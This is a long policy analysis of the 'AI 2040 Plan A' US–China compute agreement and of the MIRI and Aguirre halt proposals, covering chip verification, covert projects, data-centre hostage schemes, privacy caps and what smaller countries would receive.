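Alexander's statement that the United States would know where at least 98.5% of China's chips were is therefore too strong. The middle estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is also large in absolute terms. It is more than all known American computing clusters had in October 2025, according to Abecassis and colleagues' blueprint. But this is how much China could acquire before anyone looked for it, and American intelligence agencies would then have years to find it. The scenario's own branch about a secret Chinese project assumes about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

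### How much a shortage of chips slows a covert project

A covert project with half a million chips could do little if AI progress depended mainly on having many more. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that with a tenth of the computing power, the final acceleration to superintelligence would be six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving today.

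The group gives this estimate only for a tenfold cut in computing power, so the lower rows of this table are extrapolations. If the same pattern held, each further tenfold cut would multiply the time by six again, and a hundredth of the computing power would make the acceleration 6 × 6 = 36 times slower. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, so a covert project with 500,000 would have a two-hundredth of that amount.

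| Computing power available | Slowdown, low end | Slowdown, best guess | Slowdown, high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth (the group's estimate) | 3.5 times | 6 times | 8 times |
| A hundredth (extrapolated) | 12 times | 36 times | 64 times |
| A two-hundredth (extrapolated) | 18 times | 62 times | 120 times |

An acceleration that took a year with all the chips would then take a covert project 62 years, or 18 at the low end. The scenario's own estimate is shorter, at somewhat more than a decade according to Alexander, and one reader worked out from its secret-project branch that superintelligence would arrive around 2044. The most likely reason for the difference is that a covert project could use every algorithm that the open companies published. Whichever figure is right, a covert project would have to stay hidden for many years, and the AI Futures Project puts the chance that one would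 both stay hidden and move fast enough to win at under 10%.

### Guarding weights and slowing algorithms

A covert project that stole the weights of a top-expert-level model would have only the last stretch of development left, which takes two months with everybody's chips. On the extrapolation above, a project with a two-hundredth of the chips would need about ten years for that stretch, or three at the low end. The plan therefore bans open-weight frontier models and keeps the weights in heavily guarded data centres. A project could still partly get around these protections by distilling a model through ordinary paid access. The authors have proposed measures against this but say they need better ways to limit how much ability a project could copy.

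Algorithms are harder to lock up, and the plan requires companies to publish them. To limit how much the published algorithms help anyone cheating on the agreement, the two governments would steer companies towards progress through bigger training runs and towards methods that work well only with enormous numbers of chips. Publication should also reduce the incentive to look for better algorithms, because a company that found one would have to share it with competitors straight away.

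That last argument is weak. Another reader pointed out that AI researchers have made most of their advances while publishing freely. Google published the design that almost all of today's leading language models build on, which made progress much faster. According to a comment on the announcement, co-author Romeo Dean accepted on a podcast that regulation would be essential to slowing algorithmic progress. The plan would then depend on regulators like those in the Indian example, who would have to recognise a dangerous idea before others copied it.

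### Data centres in Mongolia and Canada

Plan A also includes a measure, called "mutually assured compute destruction", to prevent a country from leaving the deal and keeping its new computing power. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack or seize them, and China would build its own in Canada, within easy reach of American forces. Mongolia and Canada would get payments, jobs and a share in the new AI economy. If the deal broke down, each side would expect the other to move against its data centres, and would destroy its own chips before letting a rival capture them. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working.

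This resembles an earlier proposal called mutually assured AI malfunction, in which countries deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. One of the proposal's inventors complained that the scenario didn't mention it, and the AI Futures Project promised to add a footnote.

The data centres would need an enormous amount of electricity. One reader put the capacity of Mongolia's grid at about 2 gigawatts. Plan A allows the United States 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. At the 1.4 kilowatts per H100 assumed earlier for the Abu Dhabi campus, they would need 7,000 gigawatts. Even if the chips of 2032 used a tenth as much power for the same work, they would need 700 gigawatts, more than half of the present generating capacity of the United States. Plan A's answer is that the power stations have to be built somewhere, so they might as well be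 built in Mongolia along with the data centres. If robots do most of the construction, this is less absurd than it sounds in 2026, but the safeguard then works only if Plan A's economic forecast is roughly right.

### The dry tinder objection

Tom Davidson made the most detailed criticism of this part of the plan in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares the plan to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wooden buildings. The deal holds back algorithms but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, anyone who controlled those chips could use them to advance AI much faster than anyone could have in 2030.

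This calculation is the slowdown estimate in reverse. Davidson assumes that ten times the computing power makes the acceleration about five times faster, so a hundredfold increase makes it 25 times faster and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times faster. An acceleration that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Replacing five with the AI Futures Project's range of 3.5 to 8 gives 6 to 30 days in 2033 and two hours to two and a half days in 2040.

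The shortest of these times are hard to believe. A reader's comment on a copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment needs a week, more chips allow more experiments in parallel but don't shorten the week. Still, an acceleration that took a month would be fast enough to cause the problem Davidson describes. Each country would fear that the other might start one in secret, and might decide to start its own first.

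#### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Plan A relies on the threat of destroying data centres to prevent this, and Davidson doubts that it would work. Inspectors would have to detect a violation within days or even hours, although the violator might have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the inspection system. The other country would then have to destroy the data centres before the violator could defend them or copy the weights elsewhere.

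Davidson worries most about whether a government would actually strike if the other country broke the agreement. Under nuclear deterrence, each country holds back because it expects retaliation. Plan A requires a country to respond to a broken rule by striking first, even though it expects to lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to strike chip factories and robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, the targets in the two countries would make up most of both economies.

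China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. Each country also stores a reserve, out of the other's reach, in proportion to the computing power it had before the deal. If only the reserves survived, China would drop from more than half of the United States' computing power to about a tenth.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, whereas evidence of a forbidden AI project might be a disagreement among experts. It also imagines a country destroying its rival's chips for reasons unrelated to any violation, such as coming out ahead because it depends less on AI. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically if they detected a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm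 could wipe out much of the world economy with nobody able to stop it.

#### When the plan would still be worthwhile

Whether dry tinder is a good reason to reject Plan A depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Take some invented figures. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a deal, 2% if Plan A runs to the end, and 30% if it collapses halfway. The plan then lowers the overall risk only if the chance of collapse, *p*, is small enough:

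2 + 28*p* < 10, so *p* must be below 29%

If the risk is 50% without a deal, 5% with a completed plan and 60% after a collapse, the plan is worthwhile unless the chance of collapse exceeds 82%. Davidson makes the same point without numbers. People who think the present course will probably end in disaster should accept a lot of dry tinder, while people who think it will probably go well have much more to lose. Davidson sympathises with the plan on balance.

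A collapse halfway might also be less dangerous than the speed of the race that followed would suggest. If the deal held until 2035, safety researchers would have had five extra years and far better AI to help them. They would know more when the race began than they do now, though this would help only if the racers took the time to use that knowledge.

#### Limiting chips instead of algorithms

Davidson would reverse the order, first freezing the construction of chips and chip factories and raising capability slowly through better software. This would leave fewer chips available to fuel a sudden jump in capability, and governments could switch to adding chips later if they needed to. A government that started with chips would find it very hard to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of them if it changed its mind.

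The main drawback is that big training runs are probably a safer way to make AI more capable. With plenty of chips, developers can use very large models that reason in text people can read and check. With fewer chips, they would be more tempted by efficient designs whose reasoning people can't read. Unlike chips, better software also leaks to covert projects, which is the main reason the paper gives for choosing chips.

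In a follow-up post, the AI Futures Project lists a scenario that limits computing power among those it would like to see worked out, and says it would be easier to enforce. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts that the build-out makes sense only if covert projects are a serious danger and if both verification and the threat of destruction are reliable. The last condition looks the least secure, so there is a strong case for Davidson's order, at least until someone shows that the threat would work.

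### Would China sign?

In the scenario, China agrees mainly because it is losing. The United States leads in both models and chips, and each improvement in AI could widen the gap. A deal that holds both countries to the same level gives China parity instead of a likely defeat. Chinese leaders also share some of American leaders' worries about social disruption and loss of control.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would see itself as losing. The essay puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, but says China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else that an AI economy would need. A confident Chinese government might doubt that a gap of months would be fatal, and so see no need for one of the most intrusive agreements in history. Measurements of open-weight models in 2026 put the best Chinese one between three and ten months behind,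 which could support either view of whether China would think it was losing.

The AI Futures Project concedes that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but argues that the United States would then have more, since whoever is behind gains from a tie. That is true, but both governments have to agree at the same time. The best time for a deal might be when neither government is sure who is ahead, or when both fear AI more than they fear each other.

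Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China to Plan A are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. They give China access to American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. American companies would object as well. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published two months before the scenario, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese government because AI could help it repress people on an unprecedented scale. Davidson shares part of this concern. He thinks that if the deal collapsed after China had caught up, China might win the race that followed, which would probably produce a single global dictator.

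Another reader objected that China could sign the deal, continue its work in secret and benefit even if the secret project failed, because the deal would have slowed the Americans. But the deal would also slow the Chinese companies that work in the open, and China would put its data centres at risk if it were caught cheating. The objection is a better reason for thorough inspections than for refusing to negotiate.

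China's interests also differ from those of its leaders. One reader noted that the authors model the American president, Congress and the AI companies separately but treat China almost as one person. An agreement that made ordinary Chinese people much richer might still weaken the officials who would have to approve it. The authors admit they know much more about AI than about politics, and they list the Chinese Communist Party's likely attitude among the questions they want experts to study.

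### The assumption of a wise American government

The scenario depends even more on its assumption about the United States than on its assumptions about China. A president sees the danger in time, persuades the country to give up a lead, lets Chinese inspectors into American data centres and sends the country's most valuable machines to Mongolia. Successors then have to keep to the agreement through at least two more presidential elections before 2040. The AI Futures Project itself expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would lose much of their advantage.

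The US government's ban on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that it can act fast against an AI company. But officials kept both their evidence and their framework for testing new models private, whereas Plan A would require the government to open American AI research to the Chinese government and the public.

A reader of the AI Futures Project newsletter thought the authors had overlooked a more likely outcome, in which the government takes over the AI companies. A government that believed superintelligence was near, and as dangerous as the authors say, would hardly leave it to private companies, and a takeover might also be popular with voters. The government could still make a deal with China afterwards, but much of the scenario's protection against concentrated power depends on having many separate companies at the frontier.

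Kokotajlo's group defends Plan A as an attempt to describe a good outcome in enough detail for others to find the faults. Alexander says Kokotajlo's most memorable reason for publishing was to set a minimum standard, so that people can ask whether a politician's AI policy would lead to a better outcome. The group is also looking for versions that would be easier to adopt, such as one in which governments see only part of each other's research. It wants others to write equally detailed scenarios for rival plans. One rival plan would have the United States regulate its own companies first and turn to China later. This would still need a wise American government, but that government could begin without waiting for China.

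## What other countries would receive under Plan A

Under Plan A, the United States and China would write rules that every other country would have to follow. In return, people everywhere could use the AIs, and some countries would also get data centres, computing power or money. Accounts of the plan differ on how firm these promises are and which countries they cover.

### Hosts, members and observers

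*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's clearest promise, that Mongolia and Canada would get payments, jobs and a share in the AI economy for hosting data centres. The superpowers would pick these hosts because they are easy to attack, so the offer is little guide to what Kenya or Peru could expect.

Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten describes a broader offer. At some point, the United States and China bring in all the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". These countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their soil, access to the AIs and a share of future AI wealth. He adds that this isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI, and calls it "a nice gesture". The AI Futures Project has not endorsed his summary.

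Kokotajlo gives other countries a larger role. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him, the agreement eventually includes every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain, and each country regulates its own companies. That would include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but not most of Africa or Latin America. The two accounts are consistent if countries that meet either condition become members and the rest become observers.

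| What other countries get | Which countries | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, jobs and a share in the AI economy | Mongolia and Canada | The scenario |
| A part in the agreement | Those with major AI programmes or chip industries | Kokotajlo |
| A share of computing power | Middle powers that join | Alexander |
| Data centres, AI access and a share of AI wealth | Observers | Alexander |
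| Use of the AIs | Everyone | Alexander |

The share of computing power could matter most. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives a prediction that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leading lab. The United States and China would presumably be two of those countries, so between one and four others would have a leading AI company of their own, and the rest would still be customers.

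### The rules they would accept

Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, either the United States or China could halt the chips in any data centre, including one in Brazil. Alexander mentions no such power for anyone else, so Brazil could not halt the chips in an American data centre.

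Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, sees some merit in Plan A's threat to destroy computing power. In comments collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he argues that the power to shut down everyone's AI is less dangerous than the power to cut off disfavoured people while exempting oneself. But halt switches on individual data centres could let the superpowers cut off others and exempt themselves.

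Observers would also have to confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all parties monitor, partly to stop anyone from secretly making weapons and partly to prevent one country from outgrowing the rest. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would pull ahead ninefold in ten years. A poor country would presumably need its own zone to share in this growth, but he doesn't say who would get one.

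### The citizen's dividend

As AIs take over most office work in the scenario, the American government starts paying people a citizen's dividend. Alexander puts it at $25,000 per person per year in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for a steep fall in prices. Governments raise the money by capping the growth of computing power and charging companies for permits.

The dividend appears to be for Americans only. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* presents it as America's response to unemployment, and *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes it as a use of American growth. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, criticised the dividend, describing it as $1 million a year per American. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* disputes much of his criticism but not that description.

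Other governments could pay their own dividends if they had permits to sell. A country with few data centres would have to rely on the share of AI wealth that Alexander mentions, but he gives no formula for it.

Even a small transfer could be worth a lot to someone living on $3 a day. The 2035 dividend would total $544 trillion for 340 million Americans. One percent of that, divided among the roughly 8 billion people elsewhere, would be $680 each. One percent of the 2033 dividend would be only $11 each.

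Recipients in other countries would find it hard to keep such payments going. The Windfall Trust warns that redistribution depends on powerful actors remaining willing to share, and that recipients need political protection once their labour matters less. Unlike Americans, who could defend their dividend at the next election, foreign recipients would have no vote in the United States.

### Limits on the public AIs

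The governments in the agreement, which the scenario calls the Consortium, make sure that the AIs they release to the public are bad at AI research, so that a covert project can't rent one to help develop a stronger AI. This would be hard to do without making the AIs less useful for other work, because much of AI research is programming and statistics, which banks and hospitals need too. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 had a similar aim and may have given worse help to engineers who weren't trying to copy anything.

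The rule also conflicts with one of the authors' policies for the near future, which is to narrow the gap between the AIs that company staff use and the ones everyone else gets. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an otherwise critical essay, praises this policy. A public AI that is deliberately poor at AI research would widen the gap in the subject that matters most to a country trying to build its own model.

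Plan A heavily taxes AI persuasion to limit manipulation. Krier called this absurd, and the authors replied that they don't love it either and would like someone to work out a better version. The tax collector would have to decide whether an AI that explains a border dispute is informing people or persuading them. That decision would matter a lot in a small country whose voters get their news from foreign AIs.

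#### The ban on new open-weight models

After 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models, though nobody would track down the old ones. According to Plan A, a covert project could use open weights to finish developing superintelligence, and terrorists could use them to design biological weapons. Published code is less dangerous, on this view, because using it requires training a new model, which takes far more computing power than stripping the safeguards from a finished one.

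Companies would still have to publish their algorithms, so any company with enough chips could build a comparable AI, and outsiders could check the code for hidden aims. They could check less of the training data, most of which would go into a closed database that only AIs could fully audit. One reader would prefer access to the weights, because researchers have more ways to look for bad behaviour in a finished model than in its code and data.

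A country with few chips would lose the most. Today it can download a model and run it on a few servers, but it couldn't follow a published training recipe if training cost $10 billion, which is Alexander's example of what it might cost in 2030. The country could keep an old model as a backup, but by the mid-2030s that model would be far behind AIs as good as top human experts.

Alexander's main defence of the ban is that frontier open-weight models may no longer exist by 2030, because no company will give away something so expensive. Amazon's release of Ergo in December 2026 shows that this hasn't happened yet. He also admits that a government might adopt the ban without the duty to publish algorithms. For most countries that would be the worst combination, since they would get neither the models nor the means to build them.

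Kokotajlo is less committed to the ban than the scenario suggests. He replied to the critical essay that Plan A would "still work OK" without it. When a reader objected that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, one author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped that defences built in the early 2030s would prevent the worst. Poor countries would be the last to get those defences, so they have reason to fear open models as well as to want them.

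### Three tiers of privacy

Plan A would allow zero data retention, under which a provider stores no requests or answers, but only on a limited number of chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* reports three worldwide caps, measured in H100-equivalents. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports that the scenario and its supplements were still being corrected on September 23, so the caps may differ between versions.

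The last two columns assume 8 billion people and the speed used earlier for chip quotas, 1,000 tokens a second per chip.

| Privacy rule | Worldwide cap | Compared with the largest tier | Chips per person | Tokens per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed zero data retention | 100,000 | One millionth | 1 for every 80,000 people | 1,080 |
| Probabilistic zero data retention | 100 million | One thousandth | 1 for every 80 people | 1.08 million |
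| No zero data retention | 100 billion | – | 12.5 each | 1.08 billion |

The fully private tier would give each person about one short request every two days. If each user got 20 requests a day, it could serve 216 million people, less than 3% of the world's population. According to the essay, only comparatively weak models could run in this tier. Weak models produce more tokens per chip, but even ten times as many tokens would allow each person only about five private requests a day.

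Alexander tells worried readers that Plan A is the only way to stop AI companies from monitoring people's chats, because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AIs. He cites a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026. It later emerged that OpenAI staff had debated, months before the shooting, whether to report the killer's chats to the police. If the essay describes the caps correctly, most conversations would not be guaranteed zero data retention.

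The middle tier is more generous, allowing about 540 short requests per person per day, which is plenty for ordinary use. The tier's value depends on what "probabilistic" means, which the essay doesn't explain. A provider might keep a random sample of conversations, which could be one in a million or one in three, or it might keep only those that a filter flags as dangerous.

The caps would also become more restrictive as the world built more chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the same caps would let up to half of them run under the middle rule. Once the largest tier was full, the two private tiers together would make up only about 0.1% of the total.

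Safety is one reason for some limit. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that safety systems compatible with zero data retention check each exchange separately, but some serious risks show up only across several. For example, someone could split a weapons project into fifty questions that each look harmless. OpenAI is previewing a system intended to strengthen safeguards across exchanges without giving up zero data retention. If it works well, the case for such a tight cap will be much weaker.

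### Who could read the traffic

To verify the agreement, inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan's optical taps in data centres would let governments read AI traffic as plain text. People are expected to do nearly all their business, engineering and politics with AI, so whoever controlled the taps could watch nearly all economic life. The essay compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

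The essay's author doubts that the privacy rules would last. A country that leaves the deal risks losing its data centres, but the author finds nothing similar that would make either superpower keep its promises on data retention. Governments could drop those promises and keep the rest of the deal.

Alexander replies that chip rules of this kind are normal, since the United States already requires factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax to register and submit to inspections, and nobody calls it a police state. This is a fair answer about chips, but it doesn't address monitoring how people use AI, because drug inspectors count pills and don't learn what patients tell their doctors.

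Kokotajlo replies that surveillance would be worse under nearly every other plan, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* adds that the US government can already see into American data centres if it wants to, and that the taps would let the public and foreign governments see the same things.

These arguments are much stronger for training AIs than for using them. Publishing a company's training code helps people find a built-in bias, but it doesn't protect what customers type. Another commenter points out that the US government currently has to ask a company for its records and give a reason, whereas a tap would give it direct access. Customers abroad, such as a Kenyan ministry that rents an American AI, already have to trust the company and the US government, and under Plan A they might have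 to trust Chinese inspectors too.

One reader expects companies with equally capable AIs to compete on privacy rather than capability. European governments might also audit a shared AI together, since each would want to use it for state secrets without the others listening. According to the essay, foreigners probably would not be allowed to use such a service.

Kokotajlo also conceded that the plan would still work if a much larger share of AI use were under zero data retention. Other governments could therefore demand higher caps before joining, without threatening the rest of the agreement.

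### Decisions by bargaining clout

The Consortium bans training practices that a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. The scenario gives no formula for clout. If it followed computing power, the United States would have 35% of the votes in 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%. The two superpowers could outvote all other countries together, but when they disagreed, the other countries' votes would decide the outcome. This would give countries with chips real influence. But clout also comes from armies, trade and control of the halt switches, which would shift most of it back to the superpowers.

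*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that either superpower would let other countries break a tie. A procedure for breaking ties that suited one would tend not to suit the other, so its author suspects that the gap in the plan is deliberate.

Kokotajlo replies that case-by-case bargaining would still be an improvement. For a country without chips, that depends on what would happen without the plan. If one company or government would otherwise control superintelligence by 2030, a weak voice in a consortium is much better than none. If AI progress turns out to be slow, the country will have given up new open models and let two foreign governments control its data centres, and gained very little in return.

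A harder problem, raised by a reader, is that for any plan that shares power, there is a similar plan in which the governments running it keep the power for themselves, and they would prefer that one. Why would China agree to Plan A with privacy rules when it could have Plan A without them? The reply was that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them democratic, are much better than one dictator. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the superpowers would keep the promises that only benefit others.

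### If a small country lost its access

If the US government told American companies to stop serving a country of ten million people, that country could turn under Plan A to a Chinese company, or perhaps a European one, with AIs about as good. This would be a clear improvement on 2026, but it might not last. Alexander observes that foreign companies comply when the US government tells them to block American users, and they might also comply if it told them to drop a small customer.

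If Washington and Beijing acted together, the country would have few options. They could disable its chips as well as cut off its subscriptions, leaving it with old open models on whatever machines still worked. Mongolia or Canada could threaten to cut the power to the data centres they host, but that would be very risky because two nuclear powers had promised to fight over those machines. Other countries would have no comparable threat to make.

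Other countries could complain about their AI service, but someone in power would need time to consider the complaint. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement imagines the American regulator asking the president to press other leaders to abandon a risky training method. The president is busy with the Australian prime minister, a war in the Middle East and an environmental conference. A small country's complaint would have to wait behind all of these.

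Neither Alexander's essays nor the authors' replies to their critics settle what such a country would most want in writing:

- how much AI use or computing power each country gets, and by what rule
- what the AIs cost abroad, and who pays for countries that can't afford them
- how the superpowers calculate the share of AI wealth, and for how long they owe it
- on what grounds they may halt a country's chips or end its access, and with how much notice
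- who hears an appeal
- what happens to a country that refuses to join or wants to leave.

The United States and China could settle most of these points without changing the rest of the plan. Countries that make chip equipment or host data centres are best placed to insist on this, and they will have the most leverage before they hand over the halt switches.

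## Plans that halt AI development and keep existing systems in use

Plan A would let AI reach the level of top human experts and then hold it there. Two proposals from 2025 would stop AI development much earlier. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could train much more capable general-purpose models until researchers knew how to make them safe, which might take decades.

### Training limits in the MIRI draft

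Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with anything like present methods would risk human extinction. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty of 15 articles with notes on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition and would at first be the only members of its executive council. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

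Scher and colleagues admit that governments would not sign such a treaty today, and that it would mean giving up the American lead and some useful AI. As a sign of public support, they cite a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public accepts it.

No one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the number of computing operations instead.

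| Training run, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer reports its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions |
| Above 10^23, to retrain an existing model | Banned |

These limits are low enough to prevent anyone from training another model like DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from the end of 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. A new technical agency could grant exceptions for fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

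The draft is inconsistent about the middle band. The article requires written approval from both countries' inspectors, while the notes describe only a duty to report. The difference would determine whether two foreign governments could veto a Brazilian university's project.

Members would also have to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and keep it in a facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that this many chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years for 10^24. Someone with a cluster this small could therefore reach the lower limit, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

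At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 tokens a second per chip, an unregistered cluster could serve about 35,000 light users. It could not hold the largest open models, at least on H100s. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, needs three eight-chip servers, and the draft gives that setup as an example of a cluster that owners must register.

### Inspections and limits on research

Inspectors would use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun declared work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could prevent most training by requiring slow cables. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, owners would have to switch the chips off.

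Secret sites are a harder problem. Any member could request a surprise inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to open the site. But the executive council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers. Members would offer whistleblowers asylum. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, which might discourage it, but a government with something to hide would probably accept the suspicion.

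The limits on research are more controversial. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls about threefold a year. Ability that takes 10^24 operations today would then take 10^22 in a little over four years:

3^4.2 ≈ 100

By then, someone with 16 unregistered H100s could train the forbidden model in a week. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, better AI chips, and kinds of AI other than machine learning. The technical agency would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor. Members could not fund, publish or teach the banned research.

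American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in risky organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 research staff, few enough for intelligence agencies to plausibly follow. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI. The draft would restrict the freedom of many researchers and might still miss the few who could build such an AI.

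### States that refuse to join

A country that stayed out would normally get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members. Members would also need permission to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes the processors in nearly all phones and laptops.

If members had credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits, they could impose sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage, seize or bomb its data centres. One member could act alone, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues include safeguards, such as a ban on annexing territory and a duty to explain each attack publicly. A small country would still have to trust a superpower's evidence, and it would have no seat on the council that reviewed the attack.

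To leave, a member would have to give 12 months' notice, then hand over or disable all its registered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. South Korea, for example, would lose much of its chip industry, and with it the bargaining power that might have made others listen to its complaint.

### Which AI people could still use

The treaty would let existing services continue, and ChatGPT is the notes' own example.

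| Who | What they could still do | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in member states | Use existing AI services | The provider's terms |
| Companies and governments in member states | Run existing models in large data centres, with chips they own | Registration and inspection |
| Owners of small clusters in member states | Run open-weight models that are already public | None, up to 16 H100-equivalents |
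| Researchers in member states | Build specialised AI for medicine, materials, climate and similar fields | The training limits, unless the agency grants an exception |
| Non-members | Rent chips and use models in member states over the internet | Monitoring, and the coalition could end this access |

Countries that refused to join would therefore depend almost entirely on metered access. Members could own chips, but the draft does not guarantee them any amount of AI or a price for it. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure only as a possible incentive for countries to join.

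The price might also fall more slowly, because the draft restricts research on better chips and algorithms, including inference algorithms, and lets the council cap chip production. If demand kept growing, rich customers could outbid poor ones for the available chips.

There is also some doubt about which existing models would qualify as safe. According to the notes, the AIs of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. That would be harder to argue for Claude Fable 5.2. Scher and colleagues warn that if a model can substantially automate AI research, governments have to control how people use it as well as how companies train it. A halt signed in 2027 might therefore need to restrict some services that people were already paying for.

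### Aguirre's rule against combining three abilities

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, allows considerably more. Its author, Anthony Aguirre, is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on dangerous technology. Aguirre thinks the most acute dangers come from AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at the same time. A system that lacks one of these properties can still be very useful. Aguirre would allow a brilliant general model that answers questions but does not act independently, a modest but trustworthy personal assistant, and a self-driving car that can only drive.

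Aguirre would at first impose strict liability on companies that built the triple combination, rather than ban it outright. They would have to pay for harm even if nobody proved negligence, and each company involved could have to pay for all of it. In some cases executives could face criminal charges. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it. Regulators would later add licences, with stricter safety requirements for more capable systems.

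Governments could introduce liability quickly, without first agreeing on detailed technical standards. But liability is a poor deterrent against a disaster too large for any company to pay for, and Aguirre accepts that the public needs regulation as well. It is also hard to guarantee that a model will stay passive. Someone can write a simple program that prompts a question-answering model for the next step, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats. The model then works as an agent even though its developer never sold it as one.

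As a backstop, *How to not build AGI* proposes capping the total computing behind any AI output at 10^27 operations and the speed of any system at 10^20 operations a second. About 100,000 H100s running at full capacity would reach the speed cap. The cap on total computing is a thousand times the MIRI limit. Frontier training runs would take about four and a half years to grow a thousandfold if they kept growing 4.5-fold a year.

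The two limits differ so much because they have different purposes. The MIRI group wants to stop before AI can automate AI research. Aguirre wants the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence and leaves the dangers of AI below that level to liability and regulation. He concedes that a compute cap probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the cap is quite low.

The AI tools in the Nairobi clinics and the Sierra Leonean schools would pass Aguirre's test easily, because a clinician or a pupil made every decision. Fable 5.2, working alone for days, might fail it, and if it did, Anthropic would have to make it less autonomous, prove that people could control it, or accept the highest liability.

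### Meters built into chips

Aguirre would enforce the caps through the chips. A chip could be designed to work only after receiving a message with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. *How to not build AGI* lists several controls that could work this way.

A location check would show whether a chip was where its owner declared it to be. One method is to time the chip's reply to a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server.

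A list of permitted connections would specify which other chips each chip may exchange data with. If chips were confined to closed groups of 16, their owner could still use them to run models that answer questions, but could not connect thousands of them to train a frontier model.

An expiring licence would allow a set amount of training or inference, measured in time, operations or possibly tokens. The chip would count down and stop at zero until a new licence arrived. For example, a ministry that ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 H100s would use at most about 1.4 × 10^22 operations a week:

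24 × 990 trillion × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^22

If the ministry received a licence for that amount each Monday, the key holder could shut the system down within about a week by withholding the next licence.

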